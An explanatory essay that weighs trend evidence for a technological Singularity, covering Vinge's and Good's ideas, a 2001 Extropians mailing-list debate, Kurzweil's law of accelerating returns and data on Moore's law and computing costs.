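# Indirect evidence for a technological Singularity: what trends in technology and growth can and cannot show

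## What is a technological Singularity, and what could count as indirect evidence for one?

A technological Singularity is a hypothetical change, driven by technology, that would transform human affairs so quickly and deeply that earlier ways of forecasting would fail. Some writers expect it to come from progress of every kind continuing to speed up, and others from a single decisive event, the arrival of minds more capable than any human. Nobody has observed a Singularity, so anyone who thinks one is coming has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the speed of computer chips, the dates of great inventions, the long record of population and output, or the way tools help people make better tools.

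The term goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 memoir, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about how the ever faster progress of technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving smoothly, often because its value goes to infinity.

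In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good described one way a Singularity could happen. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human minds far behind. Good called the machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

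Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted both passages in *Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. He named four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. All but the last depend on better hardware, which had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades. From that trend, he expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030.

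So Vinge was using a trend as evidence for an event that had no precedent in the trend. He knew this was awkward. He reported that some participants at a 1992 workshop thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's computing power, and most thought parity was ten to forty years away. A few suspected that single neurons do so much computing that these machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If those few were right, Vinge wrote, hardware improvement would start to level off in the early 2000s, because people would fail to automate the design work needed for further progress, and there might never be a Singularity.

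The idea caught on among transhumanists, people who want to use technology to take humans past their biological limits. The Extropians, a Californian group of transhumanists, used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy. According to *The Extropian Creed*, Max More and his friend T. O. Morrow published 50 copies of the first issue of their magazine in 1988, and an email list followed in 1991. They founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), traces the Extropians' faith in free markets to Friedrich Hayek and Ayn Rand. *The Tomorrow People*, Jim McClellan's (1995) cover story for the British *Observer*, presented them as a cult whose members hoped to live for ever.

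Their email list, the Extropians list, became a main forum for arguing about the Singularity. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) complained that such conversations wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and 13 did. Vinge replied, and in September 1998 the discussion moved to the list for two weeks of open debate.

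### What the word has meant

The participants in Hanson's discussion meant several different things by "Singularity", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three of them in his contribution, *Singularity and Predictability*. "Verticality" is a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast. "Superintelligence" is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence. "Unpredictability" is a point beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Bostrom asked whether it would count as a Singularity if superintelligence arrived and progress became extremely fast, but people could still foresee a good deal. He thought the question was purely verbal, but worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another.

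He also thought it a mistake to include unpredictability in the definition. If people could know nothing about the world after a Singularity, they would have no reason to try to bring about a good one. Some things also looked predictable to him. Competing agents would probably still follow some economic logic, and the values of whoever built the first superintelligence would shape what it did.

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that it would produce kinds of progress that people would find harder to understand than those of the past. He regarded verticality as only a plausible side effect and did not expect anything to become infinite. He chose the word "singularity" because physicists use it for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and they need a more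 complicated one.

Definitions went on multiplying. More, in More and Kurzweil, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, a dialogue with the inventor who did most to popularise the idea of accelerating change, felt obliged to begin with three of his own. By 2010 Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, could list nine:

- accelerating change, meaning exponential or faster growth of technology
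- technology that speeds up its own improvement
- an intelligence explosion of Good's kind
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a prediction horizon
- a shift to a new form of organisation, as when single cells joined into bodies
- a crisis that growing complexity brings on
- an inflexion point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow
- infinite progress in a finite time, which hardly anyone defends

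Sandberg found three main clusters of definitions: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. These match Bostrom's three fairly closely. The inflexion point definition is the strange one, because it defines a Singularity as the moment when acceleration ends.

Trend data are far more relevant to some of these meanings than to others. Sandberg pointed out that fitting a curve to history assumes the Singularity is part of a large process already under way. He concluded that such data can probably neither support nor refute the intelligence explosion and prediction horizon versions. One of the models he reviewed shows why. If human intelligence stays at 100 on some scale while machine intelligence starts at 10 and gains 2 points a year, machines catch up after 45 years without any acceleration, and a historian of economic growth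 might have noticed very little until shortly before. Growth could also speed up for centuries without anyone building a machine able to design its successor.

Other writers have separated the two ideas for similar reasons. Bostrom opens his later book *Superintelligence* by observing that economic history looks like a sequence of ever faster growth modes, then says he places little weight on this observation. The working paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) uses "singularity" only for self-improving artificial agents that quickly become far more intelligent than people. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) describes a "hard takeoff" whose warning signs would be like those before an avalanche or an earthquake. A smooth curve through past data would give poor warning of such a takeoff.

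Still, Sandberg's verdict applies better to broad historical series, such as world population, than to measurements of a particular precondition. If a human-level machine needs a certain amount of computing power, a hardware trend helps estimate when that precondition will be met, even if it cannot show that the rest will follow.

### Four growth curves

Sandberg's "accelerating change" covers both exponential and faster growth, and the difference matters a great deal.

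Exponential growth follows N(t) = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the starting size and r is the constant growth rate. The doubling time, ln 2 / r, is therefore also constant. At 1 per cent a year, it is about 69 years.

In double exponential growth, the growth rate rises exponentially. If the rate starts at r and rises at rate b, then N(t) = N₀ exp[(r/b)(e^(bt) − 1)]. N(t) becomes enormous but stays finite at every date.

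Hyperbolic growth follows N(t) = C/(T − t), where C is a constant and T a fixed date. Its percentage growth rate is 1/(T − t), which equals N/C, so the rate doubles when N doubles. N doubles whenever the years left before T halve. With 100 years to go, the first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5. N doubles infinitely many times before T, when the formula divides by zero.

Logistic growth obeys N′(t) = s(K − N)N, where N′ is the increase in N per unit of time, s is a constant and K is the ceiling on N. While N is small compared with K, the curve is almost exponential. Growth is fastest when N reaches half of K, the inflexion point, and then slows as N nears the ceiling.

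In the table below, all four quantities start at 1 and initially grow by 1 per cent a year. The growth rate of the double exponential doubles every 50 years, the hyperbola's T is year 100, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1.62 |
| 75 | 2.12 | 3.74 | 4.00 | 2.04 |
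| 87.5 | 2.40 | 5.50 | 8.00 | 2.27 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 8.37 | 100 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 2.72 | 8.71 | no finite value | 2.52 |
| 200 | 7.39 | about 50,000 | formula no longer applies | 5.06 |

At year 50 the hyperbola and the double exponential differ by 3 per cent, well within the error of most historical estimates, yet only the hyperbola becomes infinite, at year 100. The exponential and logistic columns are nearly as hard to tell apart for the whole first century. We may therefore be unable to tell from a good fit to past data whether growth will level off, continue or become infinite.

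A hyperbolic fit also does not predict that anything will really become infinite. Sandberg compares such formulas to the equations of gravity, whose singularities mark the limits of the theory. On this view, T is a date by which the pattern has to break. Growth may enter a new, faster regime or slow down, and we cannot tell which from the fit alone.

Plain exponential growth has no such date, and no point at which it "takes off". On an ordinary graph, though, it looks flat for a long time and then very steep. The writer Damien Broderick, another contributor to the 1998 discussion, named the Singularity "the Spike" after that shape and expected the curve to steepen only later. But where the curve appears to steepen depends on the scale of the vertical axis. A quantity with growth rate r is multiplied by e^(rs) over any s years, so rescaling the axis by that factor produces the same picture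 with the steep part s years later. If a quantity doubles every ten years, a graph drawn in 1950 and one drawn in 2000, each scaled to its own present, will show the same flat past and steep present. Predicting a Singularity from an exponential trend therefore requires a separate threshold, such as the computing power of a brain or the fastest pace at which people can adapt.

### From a rising curve to a Singularity

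The argument from trends, spelled out, is a chain of four steps:

1. A proxy measure, meaning a countable quantity such as chip speed or the number of patents, has been rising, perhaps faster and faster.
2. The proxy stands for technological progress as a whole.
3. The pattern will continue.
4. Its continuation amounts to a Singularity.

Establishing the rise requires a long series of measurements made with a single method, and enough of them to tell one curve from another. It also requires some protection against choosing data to fit one's hopes. Sandberg warns that change can appear to speed up because records are fuller for recent times and because recent events seem more dramatic. People can easily pick convenient data points without meaning to, and those who already believe in a Singularity are the most likely to try fitting a curve that contains one.

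A run of faster chips cannot show whether processor speed represents progress in general. In a post to the list, Hanson paraphrased Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of processors, then remarked that it was unclear which measures of "progress" were valid. Agreement among independent measures, such as output per person, lifespan and the cost of energy, would help. Alexander Chislenko, who also took part in the 1998 discussion, suspected that people watch whichever quantity is about to peak because it is the most exciting trend of the day. Vinge granted the point but thought computing deserved special attention because powerful computation has a plausible connection with superhuman intelligence. That is a reasonable answer, but it changes the argument, because computing power then matters as an ingredient of a machine mind rather than as a sample of general progress.

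The pattern will continue only if whatever produced it keeps working, so evidence about causes and limits matters more here than how well the curve fits. For example, Sandberg reports that several researchers found that world population followed a hyperbola well, but it has not done so since 1970.

The last step requires a link between the rising quantity and the event that is supposed to follow. Vinge himself described one way the link might fail, though he did not claim it was true. In what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" (Moore's law being the steady doubling of chip density), the best achievable effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount to what software can do, so exponential growth in chips would produce only linear growth in abilities. Hardware could improve rapidly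 for decades without the expected event happening.

The argument succeeds only if all four steps are true. Someone who gives each step a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a chance of about 24 per cent. That figure applies only to this argument. The chance of a Singularity could still be higher, because a machine like Good's might arrive by a route that did not show up in any trend.

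For that reason Vinge also proposed symptoms to watch for. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work until it caused lasting unemployment, and the best research groups would no longer run short of skilled people. Engineers would begin to get very large systems to work by less predictable methods, closer to biology than to conventional software engineering. Today's neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming line by line, fit that last description well. He also listed signs against a Singularity, such as hardware that stops improving and large software projects that keep failing because of their complexity. Symptoms like these bear more directly on superhuman intelligence than a growth curve does, but most of them would appear only when the change was already close.

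## What evidence did transhumanists offer when a sceptic asked for it in 2001?

On 3 September 2001, Tim Maroney asked the Extropians mailing list for quantitative evidence that technology was accelerating, in a post titled *technological accleration?* [sic]. He had been arguing on another list with people who believed in a religious "new aeon" and cited the unprecedented acceleration of technology in the twentieth century as support. None of them could produce a scholarly source. He turned to the Extropians because he had noticed that believers in the Singularity assumed the same acceleration.

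The sceptic had yet to see one of the transhumanists' steep curves drawn as a real graph, with a measurable quantity on each axis. He ruled out Moore's law, which measures only the density of computer circuits, and population growth, which doesn't measure technology in general either. He suspected that the acceleration might be "a kind of horizon effect". He did not explain the phrase, but he pointed out that each of at least the last eight centuries had brought major technological changes, so people in any of them might have thought they lived in exceptional times.

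Anders Sandberg, who later wrote the survey of Singularity models described above, replied within the hour and agreed that Maroney was right to ask. He answered the horizon effect by arguing that if technology is accelerating, every age really is the fastest so far, whereas a slowdown would leave a visible golden age in the past. That is true, but eight eventful centuries would also fit a steady pace of change. For data, he suggested the website of Ray Kurzweil, who was collecting exponential graphs. He also suggested broad quantities such as energy production per head or the efficiency of motors.

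When Maroney looked at Kurzweil's graphs that evening, he found no sources for the data and could not tell what the vertical axes of the more sweeping graphs measured. Life expectancy was rising in a straight line. He accepted that DNA sequencing and internet connections might become very cheap, but did not think this would be a social revolution.

Energy use per head was a better suggestion. Visualizing Energy's *Does population growth drive energy use?* gives figures of about 2 gigajoules per person per year 15,000 years ago, 20 in 1850 and 76 in 2021. Energy use per head therefore doubled about every 4,500 years before 1850 and about every 90 years afterwards. This measurable quantity did accelerate, but three points give only two growth rates, which are too few to tell whether growth jumped once at the industrial revolution or is still accelerating.

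Motor efficiency cannot accelerate for long, because no motor can deliver more energy than it takes in. *Toward Green Mobility* (Ausubel, Marchetti and Meyer, 1998) fitted the history of engine improvements with a logistic (S-shaped) curve.

### Trains, longbows and control data

Maroney's best point was that an exponential graph for computers or the internet can't show that today's technology is special unless we also know what the graphs for earlier technologies looked like when they were new. He asked whether anyone had plotted miles travelled per head in the first decades of the railway, or casualties per bowman-hour in the century after the invention of the longbow, and whether those curves would be any less exponential. He called these earlier curves "control data", by analogy with experiments, where results from a treated group mean little without an untreated group to compare them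 with.

Ausubel and colleagues had reported three years earlier that, excluding walking, Americans had increased their travel per head by 4.6 per cent a year since 1880, and the French had increased theirs by about 4 per cent a year since 1800. At those rates, travel doubles about every 15 years in America and every 18 in France. Travel therefore grew roughly exponentially for more than a century without leading to a Singularity. Exponential growth alone is not a sign of anything special, though computing power did grow much faster than travel, doubling about every two years.

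In the same work, American travel per head grew by only 2.7 per cent a year when walking was included, which means it doubled every 26 years. Leaving out walking makes growth look faster because people had always walked, while travel by machine started from almost nothing. Any measure that counts only the new technology will have the same effect.

In his next reply, Sandberg argued that aggregates are interesting because most individual growth curves are S-curves. An example would be the distance people travel regardless of vehicle. The American record partly supports him, since total travel kept growing as canals, railways, roads and airways succeeded one another. But worldwide, growth in total travel has slowed. According to the World Economic Forum's *Are we reaching 'peak travel'?* (2015), people travelled 0.2 trillion kilometres by vehicle in 1900, 3.3 trillion in 1950 and over 40 trillion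 in 2010. Growth averaged nearly 6 per cent a year up to 1950 and a little over 4 per cent afterwards. The slowdown was sharper per head, because population grew faster after 1950.

### What counts as one revolution?

Maroney also wanted a measure of how much technology changes society. He was nearly forty, and the personal computer was the only major invention of his lifetime that he thought had caused anything like a social revolution. He believed that people had invented and deployed more socially important things in the 75 years before 1951 than in the 50 years after. Sandberg had said that a slowdown would leave this kind of golden age in the past. However, Maroney's comparison favoured the earlier period, because even at a steady rate 75 years would produce 50% more inventions than 50 years.

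The science-fiction writer Charlie Stross answered with examples. More than 60 per cent of people in Britain now owned a mobile phone, so calls reached a person rather than a place. Ready meals had replaced cooking that once took a household perhaps ten to twenty hours a week. The Royal Air Force had noticed that applicants for pilot training had far quicker reflexes than applicants in 1940, and put this down to computer games. Spike Jones added that his flying instructor had seen a similar benefit from games in 1982.

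Maroney accepted that mobile phones and the internet were revolutionary, but complained that the case was "still anecdotal". He asked for sources on cooking and reflexes. Stross admitted that he had been "purely speculative and anecdotal" about the cooking times.

Maroney's own reply brought out a deeper problem, which was how to count revolutions. The video recorder could count as a revolution or only as an improvement on television. Games, word processing, spreadsheets, e-mail, the Web and five other kinds of software could count as ten revolutions or as one, and that choice alone changes the total for the late twentieth century by nine. Earlier periods raise the same difficulty, since one could count electricity once or count every electrical appliance separately. Maroney had no rule for deciding, so his claim of a lull was as anecdotal as Stross's answer to it.

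Dan Clemmensen wrote that since 1951, computing and semiconductors had produced the equivalent of a fundamental breakthrough every two years, each with as much effect on society as the telephone or the aeroplane. He offered no measurement to support this comparison. Even if we accept it, one breakthrough every two years is a constant rate, which would give 25 breakthroughs in 50 years but no acceleration.

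Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on encryption, recommended Robin Hanson's study of world output since prehistory rather than a count of inventions. In that study, each new kind of economy had grown much faster than the one before. Output can be compared across inventions because prices put washing machines and mobile phones on one scale. The study also covered the economies that earlier technologies had created, so it contained something like the control data Maroney wanted. Mike Lorrey also favoured economic data, because he thought inventions matter only when people apply them.

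Finney's answer came closest to the graph Maroney had asked for. But total output rises with population, which Maroney had ruled out, so output per head would have been a better measure. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann later objected more broadly, in IEEE Spectrum's *Singular Simplicity*, that new markets and a finer division of labour can make an economy grow without being technological progress. Output data can therefore show that the economy has accelerated, but we need a further argument to conclude that technology has too.

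### The gaps between advances in physics

Maroney had also remarked that physics had seen no paradigm shift since quantum physics, eighty years before. Sandberg asked how anyone would measure a paradigm shift. He suggested a more objective method, which was to list the dates when physicists introduced a new fundamental force or unified old ones. His list ran as follows:

- gravity and magnetism, known since antiquity
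- electricity, in the 1700s
- James Clerk Maxwell's unification of electricity and magnetism, 1873
- the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, 1921
- the weak nuclear force, which causes a form of radioactive decay, 1933
- the unification of electromagnetism with the weak force, 1967
- quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the modern theory of the strong force, 1973

He gave the gaps between these dates as about 2,000, 123, 48, 14, 34 and 6 years. The 14 should be 12, but the error doesn't affect the argument. To him, progress seemed to "speed up quite a bit", though he called his resolution extremely crude.

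The result depends heavily on which events are chosen. QCD does not meet Sandberg's own criterion, because it neither introduced a force nor unified two forces. If a new theory of a known force counts, so should general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Isaac Newton's 1687 theory of gravity has an even better claim, since it explained falling objects and the motions of the planets with one law.

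| Events counted | Gaps in years, oldest first | Years from the last event to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg's list | 2,000, 123, 48, 12, 34, 6 | 53 |
| Sandberg's list without QCD | 2,000, 123, 48, 12, 34 | 59 |
| Sandberg's list plus Newton and Einstein | 1,940, 63, 123, 42, 6, 12, 34, 6 | 53 |

On all three lists, advances came much more often after 1873 than before. But within the twentieth century, the gaps between advances don't shorten steadily on any list. If we include Einstein, physics already had a six-year gap between advances by 1921.

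Sandberg's list of intervals between events also leaves out the one still running, which had lasted 28 years in 2001. He noticed this himself, and wrote that if physics is a limited field, its advances should follow something like an S-curve, and the delay in unifying the remaining forces might be a sign of that. By 2026 the unfinished interval had reached 53 years, longer than any completed interval on his list since 1873.

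Sandberg's gaps shrink from 2,000 years to 6 in five steps, so on average each is about 31 per cent as long as the one before. If that trend had continued, the next advance would have taken about two years, and infinitely many more would have followed by about 1976. That did not happen, so the pattern had already failed a quarter of a century before Sandberg worked it out.

### Was it an article of faith?

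By 7 September Maroney had lost patience. He wrote that nobody had pointed him to a quantitative source on overall technological acceleration, so the believers on the list appeared to have taken it "as an article of faith". Sandberg replied that there was plenty of data on various things increasing, but that people had to go to a library for it and could interpret it in several ways. He asked what the number of patents per year really measures.

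Russell Blackford, an Australian philosopher and literary critic, thought the charge of faith too harsh. He argued that Maroney was asking for the impossible, because there was no accepted unit for the pace of technological change, and he called it "premature reductionism" to insist on a number without one. He said the case rested instead on a "consilience of inductions", the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell's term for different kinds of evidence that independently lead to the same conclusion.

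Blackford's evidence came from history, literature and art. Before the seventeenth century, a society's tools and economy might change very little during a lifetime, and people commonly thought that time moved in cycles. By the nineteenth century, people could see dramatic changes within their own lives. Science fiction arose because it now made sense to imagine a technologically different future, and fantasy arose partly because people longed to escape the ugliness of industry. Blackford found the same pressing awareness of change in the 1890s writings of William Morris, Thomas Hardy and H. G. Wells.

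This is a good answer to the horizon effect. If people in every age mistake the changes of their own time for exceptional ones, people before the seventeenth century should have done so too, and on Blackford's account most did not. His lines of evidence are less independent than he suggests, since Morris, Hardy and Wells were all Englishmen reacting to the same industrialisation. Still, they and the economic historians are unlikely to have all been mistaken about the direction of change.

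This kind of argument cannot provide a growth rate, or a reason to think that the acceleration is still going on. Blackford was confident of a massive acceleration only from about 1610 to 1969. He found the decades since then very difficult to judge without an agreed unit, though he saw flaws in the engineer Robert Zubrin's argument that progress had slowed. He allowed "crude surrogate measures", such as the top speed of vehicles and the speed of communications. The speed of ordinary journeys gives little support to the idea that acceleration has continued. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute reports that traffic speeds in North America peaked in about 1970, and that air travel became slower after 2000.

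Maroney had the stronger position on the question he asked. Nobody gave him a graph of overall technological progress, and his demand for control data weakened most of the exponential graphs people might have offered. But he was wrong about faith. Finney had sent the list a quantitative source three days earlier, and Blackford had given reasons of a kind that historians routinely accept. Together they made a decent case that technological change had sped up over several centuries. They had much less evidence that it would keep speeding up, which a forecast of a Singularity requires.

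### Looking for feedback loops

Sandberg had already proposed on 4 September that they look for feedback loops, processes whose output raises their own rate. He conceded that the graphs did not prove a Singularity was coming, but doubted that Maroney's measure of social significance would help. He questioned what anyone would learn from an index of social relevance that doubled every six years. He asked instead whether technology was spreading faster within and between societies, whether the average scientist was more efficient at solving problems than in the past, and whether any economic feedback loops made growth accelerate.

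This was an improvement because it shifted attention from the curves to their causes. The questions are also specific enough that the answer to each might be no.

*The Internet as Hyperbole* (Hannemyr, 2003) found that popular figures on the diffusion of technology did not fit other data. Politicians and journalists at the time often repeated that radio had taken 38 years to reach 50 million users, television 13 and the internet only 4. Gisle Hannemyr traced these figures to a 1997 report by the investment bank Morgan Stanley. He made his own estimates for the United States, mainly from household surveys. He started each count in the year when he judged that the technology had settled into its public role: 1878 for the telephone, 1920 for radio, 1945 for television and 1989 for the internet.

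By Hannemyr's estimates, the telephone took about 43 years to reach 50 million Americans, while radio, television and the internet each took less than ten. After ten years, radio had 56 million users, television 80 million and the internet 79 million. As a share of the population, the internet spread the slowest of these three. So adoption sped up greatly between the telephone and radio, but not between radio and the internet. The starting dates are debatable. Counting the internet from 1993, when the Mosaic web browser appeared, gives a faster rise, but the internet already had millions of American users by then. Hannemyr later found an article in a leading computing journal that cited his paper as demonstrating the claim the paper set out to refute.

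The question about economic loops is harder, because a loop can exist without producing acceleration. In a 2008 article that Econlib (2008) quoted, Hanson described two competing effects. Growth slows as innovators use up the easy ideas, and it speeds up as a larger economy allows people to explore more innovations. The stronger effect may differ from one era to another. Scientists' productivity depends on a similar balance, since they have better instruments and more knowledge than their predecessors, but the remaining problems may be harder.

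## Does the growth of computing power show that progress is accelerating?

Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, had already claimed to find a feedback loop that makes growth accelerate, with a century of computing data to support it. A subscriber posted the whole essay to the Extropians list that February, six months before Maroney asked his question. The law runs as follows:

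1. An evolutionary process uses the most capable methods from one stage to create the next stage, so it speeds up exponentially.
2. Its "returns", such as speed or value for money, therefore also rise exponentially.
3. As the process gives better value for money, it attracts more resources. The growth rate itself then rises exponentially, which makes the growth double exponential.
4. Biological evolution is one such process. Technology is another, and continues it.
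5. Any single method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, gives exponential growth only until it exhausts its potential. People then switch to a new paradigm, and exponential growth continues.

The last step protects the law from an obvious objection. Single technologies tend to follow S-curves, so a critic can always predict that the current one will level off, and Kurzweil agrees. But the same step makes the law hard to refute, since he can attribute any slowdown to a paradigm nearing its end. The third step is easier to test, because if it is right, the doubling time of computing power should keep shrinking from one paradigm to the next.

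### Forty-nine machines

Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 bought, after adjusting for inflation, for 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He used a logarithmic scale, on which exponential growth makes a straight line, and got a line that curved upwards. By his account, computing power per dollar took three years to double in the period from 1910 to 1950, two years from then until 1966, and only one year by 2001.

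Moore's law covers only the last part of this graph. Kurzweil states it as the observation by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, that engineers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every 24 months. Smaller circuits also run faster, so Kurzweil reckoned that computing power quadrupled in that time, or doubled every 12 months. He counted integrated circuits as the fifth paradigm, after electromechanical calculators and computers made from relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he wrote that a successor tends to appear because the pressure to find one grows as the limits of the current paradigm become clear. For example, engineers turned to transistors when they could not shrink vacuum tubes any further and still keep the vacuum.

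Part of Maroney's complaint does not apply to the graph. Its vertical axis measures something definite, and its data start well before the chip was invented. But the graph plots famous machines, which is a weakness because machines often become famous for being unusually fast.

Kurzweil also fitted a formula to the data. If V is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

log₁₀ V = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

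This puts V at 0.00001 in 1900, about 1 in 1950 and 2.5 billion in 2000. The doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000, and would be 0.9 in 2026. The growth rate doubles every 57 years.

### The model behind the curve

Kurzweil derived the shape of the curve from a simple model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and suppose that computing power per dollar is proportional to it, so V = c₁W. If computers help people to gain this knowledge, W grows at a rate proportional to V:

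W′ = c₂V = c₁c₂W

The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), which is plain exponential growth. Kurzweil calls this a "regular Moore's Law".

To get acceleration, he added N, the amount people spend on computing, and assumed that it grows exponentially as N₀e^(bt). What adds to knowledge is now the total amount of computing, N times V:

W′ = c₂NV = ae^(bt)W, where a = c₁c₂N₀

Dividing by W gives the growth rate of knowledge, ae^(bt), which itself rises exponentially. The solution is W = W₀ exp[(a/b)(e^(bt) − 1)], the double exponential curve described earlier. V has the same shape.

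Kurzweil printed a different solution, which simplifies to exp(Ct²), and Sandberg repeated it. In that formula the growth rate rises only linearly. This is an algebra error, but it doesn't affect the argument, because both the model and the fitted curve are double exponential.

Sandberg's objection is more important. He asked why spending on computing should grow at a steady rate when knowledge makes the economy richer and able to spend more. Suppose spending, N, is proportional to W^k, where W is knowledge. Then W′ is proportional to W^(1+k), and W becomes infinite at a finite date whenever k is above zero. That date is 1/(kg) years away, where g is the initial growth rate of W. If g is 20 per cent a year and k is only 0.1, it is 50 years away. So Kurzweil's curve, which otherwise stays finite, becomes infinite after a small and reasonable change to one assumption.

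Very weak feedback would not have this effect. Sandberg's survey includes a model in which the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of knowledge, so growth is double exponential but stays finite. In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil preferred this kind of feedback, partly because he thought infinite information was very unlikely.

In Kurzweil's model, doubling spending on computing doubles the growth rate of computing power. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) reports that computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 per cent of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 per cent in 2000. If spending rose in line with that share, the growth rate should have risen 23-fold, but on Kurzweil's own curve it only doubled. Each dollar of computing must therefore have done much less to speed up progress in 2000 than in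 1945, which fits the growing research effort chip makers have needed to sustain Moore's law.

### Did Moore's law ever hold?

In 2002 the innovation theorist Ilkka Tuomi disputed the semiconductor part of the argument in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, concluding that Moore's Law "never was valid". KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil debates ‘law of accelerating returns’ with Denton, Tuomi* (2003) announced that Kurzweil would debate his own law with Tuomi at the Accelerating Change conference. Kurzweil's 2001 essay had already answered some of Tuomi's points.

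Tuomi showed that the meaning of Moore's law kept changing. In 1965 Moore wrote about the chips with the lowest manufacturing cost per component. The number of components on them had doubled every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he switched to the most complex chips and forecast a doubling about every two years. The popular figure of 18 months did not come from him. Others later applied the law to processor power, then to whole computers, and finally to the price of computing, and Moore joked that it had become "the name given to everything that changes exponentially".

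This criticism mostly does not apply to Kurzweil. He used the 24-month version, and he argued that the best measure was speed per unit of cost rather than the number of transistors, because designers also find cleverer ways to use the transistors they have.

Tuomi then checked the number of transistors on Intel's processors. It doubled about every 22 months in the first decade of microprocessors, every 33 months after Intel introduced the 80386 family, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. The number then jumped, largely because Intel moved memory onto the processor chip. A Celeron processor released in June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and a version released a couple of months later had 19 million, with all the extra transistors used for memory.

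This irregularity is a good reason to distrust any smooth graph of Moore's law, but it doesn't show that the two-year version was wrong. Tuomi's own figures run from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, an average of one doubling every 24.5 months. The 18-month version fails badly, because it would have put well over a billion transistors on a chip by 2000.

Slower growth in transistor numbers did not hold back computing power. Nordhaus found that between 1982 and 2001, computing power grew 18 per cent a year faster than Moore's law would suggest. Those years include the Pentium families, in which Tuomi found the slowest growth in transistor numbers. The evidence here favours Kurzweil, who had always said that transistor counts were the wrong measure.

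Tuomi's argument about causes is harder to answer. He thought chips had improved so fast because of the industry's unusual economic conditions, in which supply drove development and users' needs mattered little. Mollick (2006) describes another explanation, which Tuomi rejected, that companies turned predictions from Moore's law into production goals and so helped to make them come true. If either explanation is right, the chip trend is evidence about one industry and not about a general law of evolution. Kurzweil considered the idea that the trend was only a set of industry goals, and replied that computing had been growing exponentially since long before the chip industry existed. His case therefore depends heavily on the oldest machines in his graph.

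### A larger set of machines

Nordhaus collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, about five times as many as Kurzweil, from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006. He gave a person calculating by hand a speed of one unit. For early machines he used the time they took to add numbers, and for later ones he used tests on more complex tasks. Joining different tests could have introduced large errors, so he checked his index by having a colleague run simple sums on a modern Dell computer. On that test the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation, close to the 410 billion on his index.

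The table compares his results with Kurzweil's fitted curve. The rates are logarithmic, so a fall of 69 per cent a year means that the price of computing halves each year and a dollar buys twice as much.

| Period | Yearly fall in the price of computing (Nordhaus) | Doubling time of computing per dollar (Nordhaus) | Doubling time on Kurzweil's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | about 115 years | 3.2 years (in 1920) |
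| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

The two disagree about the years before 1945. On Nordhaus's figures, computing became about 12 times cheaper between 1910 and 1950, and nearly all of that drop came after 1945. If computing power per dollar had doubled every three years, computing would have become 10,000 times cheaper over the same period. Nordhaus warns that his early data are crude and that estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three, but a threefold error is far too small to explain the difference.

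Kurzweil's starting point also looks much too low. By his formula, $1,000 of machinery in 1900 did about one calculation a day. A machine costing $100,000 would have needed a quarter of an hour for each calculation, while a person can add two five-digit numbers in about seven seconds. Nobody would have bought such a machine to save a clerk's time, yet Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers made about 120,000 calculating machines in the following decade. Starting the curve too low exaggerates growth in its early years.

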